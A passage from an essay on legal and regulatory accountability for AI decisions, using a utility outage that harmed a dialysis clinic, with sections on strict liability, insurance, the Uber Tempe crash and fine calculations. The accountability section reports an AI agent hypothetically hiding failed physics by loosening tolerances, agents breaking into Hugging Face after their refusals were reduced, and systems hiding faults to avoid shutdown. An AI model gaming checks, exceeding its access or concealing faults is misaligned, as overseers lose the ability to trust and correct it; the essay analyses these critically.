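Reasonable care wouldn't require the utility to hire her. More human oversight isn't always the careful choice.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The injured person doesn't have to find out which precaution the company skipped. The company also has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought of. Strict liability is attractive when the company has all the records. The EU's new product liability rules, described earlier, don't require proof of carelessness either.

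Htin prefers negligence to strict liability. He argues that strict liability discourages innovation by making developers pay for remote risks they couldn't foresee, and that it could stifle open-source development. He also argues that a one-time test for defects is poorly suited to AI systems because they change after release. Courts, he observes, have often started with strict liability for a new technology and moved towards negligence as they came to understand the risks.

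His argument about unforeseeable risks is weaker for a utility than for a volunteer who publishes a free model. Someone bears the loss under either rule, and under negligence it is the patient if the utility took reasonable care. A utility can spread that cost over hundreds of thousands of bills. The better objection is that a utility might go bankrupt if it had to pay for every loss in a blackout, including those that no one could have prevented.

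American law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and Mondaq's note suggests that claimants might invoke this rule when AI controls safety-critical systems. The argument would be weak for the clinic, because its patients suffered from a lack of electricity, not from contact with it.

### How contracts and insurance move the loss

A court may order the utility to pay, but contracts determine much of who pays in the end. A vendor will usually try to cap its liability and exclude indirect losses, while a careful buyer will ask for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover specified claims. Suppose that faulty software causes an outage and the utility settles with injured patients for $3 million. The vendor is to blame, but the contract limits its liability to a year's fees of $400,000:

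$3,000,000 − $400,000 = $2,600,000

The utility then turns to its insurer. According to Mondaq, standard liability and property policies may exclude AI-related losses or contain cyber exclusions that leave gaps in coverage. If the utility's policy doesn't cover the loss, the utility must pay the whole $2.6 million itself. It may ask its regulator to let it recover the money through higher prices. If the regulator agrees, the clinic would pay part of its own patients' compensation through its bills.

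The cap binds only the companies that signed the contract, so the patients could still sue the vendor for the full amount. But if the utility's terms of service limit what it owes for an interruption, the clinic may have to bear the loss itself.

Htin hopes that insurers will act as private regulators. They see claims from many companies, so they can spot patterns that a single firm would miss or hide. They can also offer a lower premium to a firm that takes a precaution, which gives the firm a reason to take it if the discount exceeds the cost. This works for risks that insurers know how to price. When they lack data, they tend to exclude the risk, and the utility loses both its cover and the insurer's scrutiny. Before a utility gives an AI control of anything, it should read its policy and ask the insurer in writing whether it covers decisions that no employee made.

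### Why the AI can't be the one that answers

In all of these arrangements, a person or an organisation bears the consequences of a wrong decision. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) argues that this is unavoidable for now and that it weakens the usual reasons for delegating. He works at Los Alamos National Laboratory and takes most of his examples from scientific computing.

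When an organisation gives people authority, it relies partly on their knowing that they could lose their jobs, professional standing or freedom if they misuse it. That knowledge influences their decisions in advance. An AI system has no career to lose. Engineers can retrain it, restrict its tools or switch it off, but one author regards this as repair rather than accountability, because the system had nothing at stake when it selected the action. The consequences fall on the people around it, a mismatch he calls the accountability asymmetry.

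He imagines an AI agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the run finish by loosening a tolerance or dropping a diagnostic, which would hide the evidence that the physics was wrong. A scientist tempted to do the same would know that she might be held responsible later. An AI might predict the damage and still choose the shortcut if its deployment rewarded it enough for finishing the run.

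His real example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each action, but people at OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, reduced its refusals and relied on containment that failed. He argues that saying the model "went rogue" puts the accountability in the wrong place.

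The most obvious objection is that none of this is specific to AI. Nobody punishes an autopilot, and the law deals with its failures by holding manufacturers and airlines responsible. DeBardeleben accepts much of this and does not want to treat the model as a legal person. He replies that liability is imposed after the harm, so it prevents harm only if it has led the organisation to set up controls that operate beforehand, such as narrow permissions, a reviewer separate from the system that proposed the action, and a way to undo it. He concedes that these controls are mostly ordinary reliability engineering.

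Another objection is that future systems might care about their own continued operation or reputation, so penalties could deter them. He thinks this is possible but dangerous, because a system that feared being shut down would have a reason to hide its faults.

He answers a harder objection less fully. If training makes a system avoid shortcuts more reliably than fear makes people avoid them, it hardly matters for safety that the system has nothing to lose. Fear of punishment is also a limited safeguard in people. It would not have helped the operator in the invented scenario, who did not know the clinic existed. The asymmetry is therefore a weak argument that AI decisions will be worse, and the paper offers no measurements showing that they are. It is a much stronger argument about who must answer for those decisions, because even a very reliable AI can't compensate a patient from its own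 money, resign, or promise on its own authority that the utility will telephone the clinics next year.

### The operator as crumple zone

Even if responsibility has to rest with people, it may rest with the wrong ones. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term mentioned earlier, "moral crumple zone", to describe this. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but Elish argued that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

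On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone.

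Uber settled with the victim's family, and a prosecutor decided that the company wasn't criminally liable. Vasquez was the only person who faced criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Htin's claim that the driver became a "liability sponge" that absolved the design of its failures is a little too strong. Federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but they also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers among the contributing factors. She wasn't blameless, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had given one person a long, dull watch over a car that mostly drove itself. People predictably lose focus in such work, and a conviction doesn't prevent the next driver from doing the same.

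Blame of this kind also changes how operators behave. Htin describes social workers who use predictive software. If they override it and a child is hurt, people blame them for ignoring the data, and if they follow it and it discriminates, people blame them for enforcing a bias. An operator in that position will probably choose the action that is easier to defend, usually following the machine. Punishing mistaken refusals, which even good operators made in the earlier drill, would make operators more likely to follow the machine.

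### How large a fine must be

Punishing companies raises a different problem, because a company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. Suppose that skipping human review saves a utility $2 million per violation, and that one violation in five leads to a sanction. These figures are invented. The utility gains from skipping review unless:

chance of a sanction × fine > gain

1/5 × fine > $2 million

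fine > $10 million

A $5 million fine would cost the utility only $1 million per violation on average, leaving it $1 million ahead. The fine needed to deter violations falls quickly as detection improves.

| Chance of a sanction | Fine needed to remove the gain | Days of one violation needed to reach it at the US maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than $40 million | 26 |
| 20% | More than $10 million | 7 |
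| 50% | More than $4 million | 3 |
| 100% | More than $2 million | 2 |

Even if NERC caught every violation, the maximum US penalty for a one-day violation would not cancel this gain. A fine as large as the whole Exelon settlement, imposed for one violation in five, would offset a gain of only $360,000. These figures don't prove that American penalties are too low, because nobody outside those companies knows what they saved, and the chance of detection in the example is made up.

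The model also omits many factors that affect deterrence. A sanctioned company may have to pay compensation, lose its regulator's goodwill or submit to years of audits, and any of these could matter more than the fine. But a fine deters less if the company can recover it through higher prices, or if the manager who skipped the review has left with her bonus before it is imposed. The model also assumes that someone at the company knows the odds and does the calculation. A utility that forgot about its register made no calculation, so a larger fine might not have prevented the lapse.

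The model doesn't account for harm, so two violations that each save $2 million would call for the same fine, even if one hurt nobody and the other killed a patient. Very large fines might also lead a utility to abandon an AI that makes fewer mistakes than its staff, or to stop keeping records that could incriminate it. Raising the chance of detection is usually better, and regulators can do so by requiring decision records and checking a random sample.

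Honest reporting is the cheapest way to raise the chance of detection, but it works only if reporting doesn't leave the company worse off. In the example, a utility that keeps quiet about a violation faces a one-in-five chance of a $10 million fine, or $2 million on average. If it reports the violation, it is certain to be sanctioned, so even if the regulator halves the fine to $5 million for honesty, reporting costs the utility $3 million more on average than keeping quiet.

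The regulator can't simply waive the fine either, or utilities would skip the review, report it and keep the savings. Suppose it sets the fine at $15 million for a violation that it discovers and $2.5 million for one that the company reports:

Keeping quiet: 1/5 × $15 million = $3 million on average

Reporting: $2.5 million

Reporting is now cheaper than silence, and both cost more than the $2 million that the utility saved.

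That calculation applies to deliberate violations. With an honest mistake, there is no gain to remove, and the regulator mostly wants to hear about it. American aviation has sensibly encouraged such reports since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. An infrastructure regulator could similarly protect an operator who reports that she approved a bad plan, while still punishing a manager who ordered her to stop reading the plans.

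### What should happen to the utility

The clinic should get its compensation first, and the utility can pay it without waiting for anyone to settle whose fault the outage was.

A licence condition would be the most effective way to prevent another outage of this kind. The regulator could require the utility to make the yearly calls to medical sites and the monthly comparison with the health authority's list, and to report how many omissions it finds. If the utility reports none for years, the regulator should check whether it is actually making the calls and comparisons.

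Whether to withdraw the AI's authority depends on the rerun described earlier. If the AI spares the clinic's feeder once the clinic is on the register, it did what the utility asked, and suspending it would achieve little. If the AI picks the clinic's feeder again, the regulator should suspend it at once and have the utility use a corrected list. The suspension order should state what would end it, such as a run without errors on feeders whose customers somebody has visited.

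A fairly small fine could remove the gain from neglect. The utility saved $20,000 a year by not checking its register, so if regulators discover one such failure in five, a fine of just over $100,000 for each year of neglect would be enough. If the utility is privately owned, the fine should come out of profits. A city-owned utility has no shareholders, so its customers or taxpayers would pay any fine. In that case, the regulator or city council would do better to publish the finding and order the utility to correct the failure.

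The operator should face no sanction, because she approved a plan that looked sound on the only information she had. The manager who decided to update the register once a year made a poor but perhaps not reckless choice, and the usual response would be to change the rule and record who approved the new one. A senior executive should explain the failure to the clinic in person and sign the undertaking to correct it, because a fine paid by the finance department doesn't show the patients that anyone has answered for what happened.

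Penalties should be harsher if somebody hid the problem. Suppose an employee had warned in the spring that the register listed no dialysis clinics, and a manager deleted the warning after the outage. The manager should then lose her job and perhaps face prosecution, and the utility should pay far more than $100,000. The employee should keep his job, and the regulator should check a year later that he still has it.
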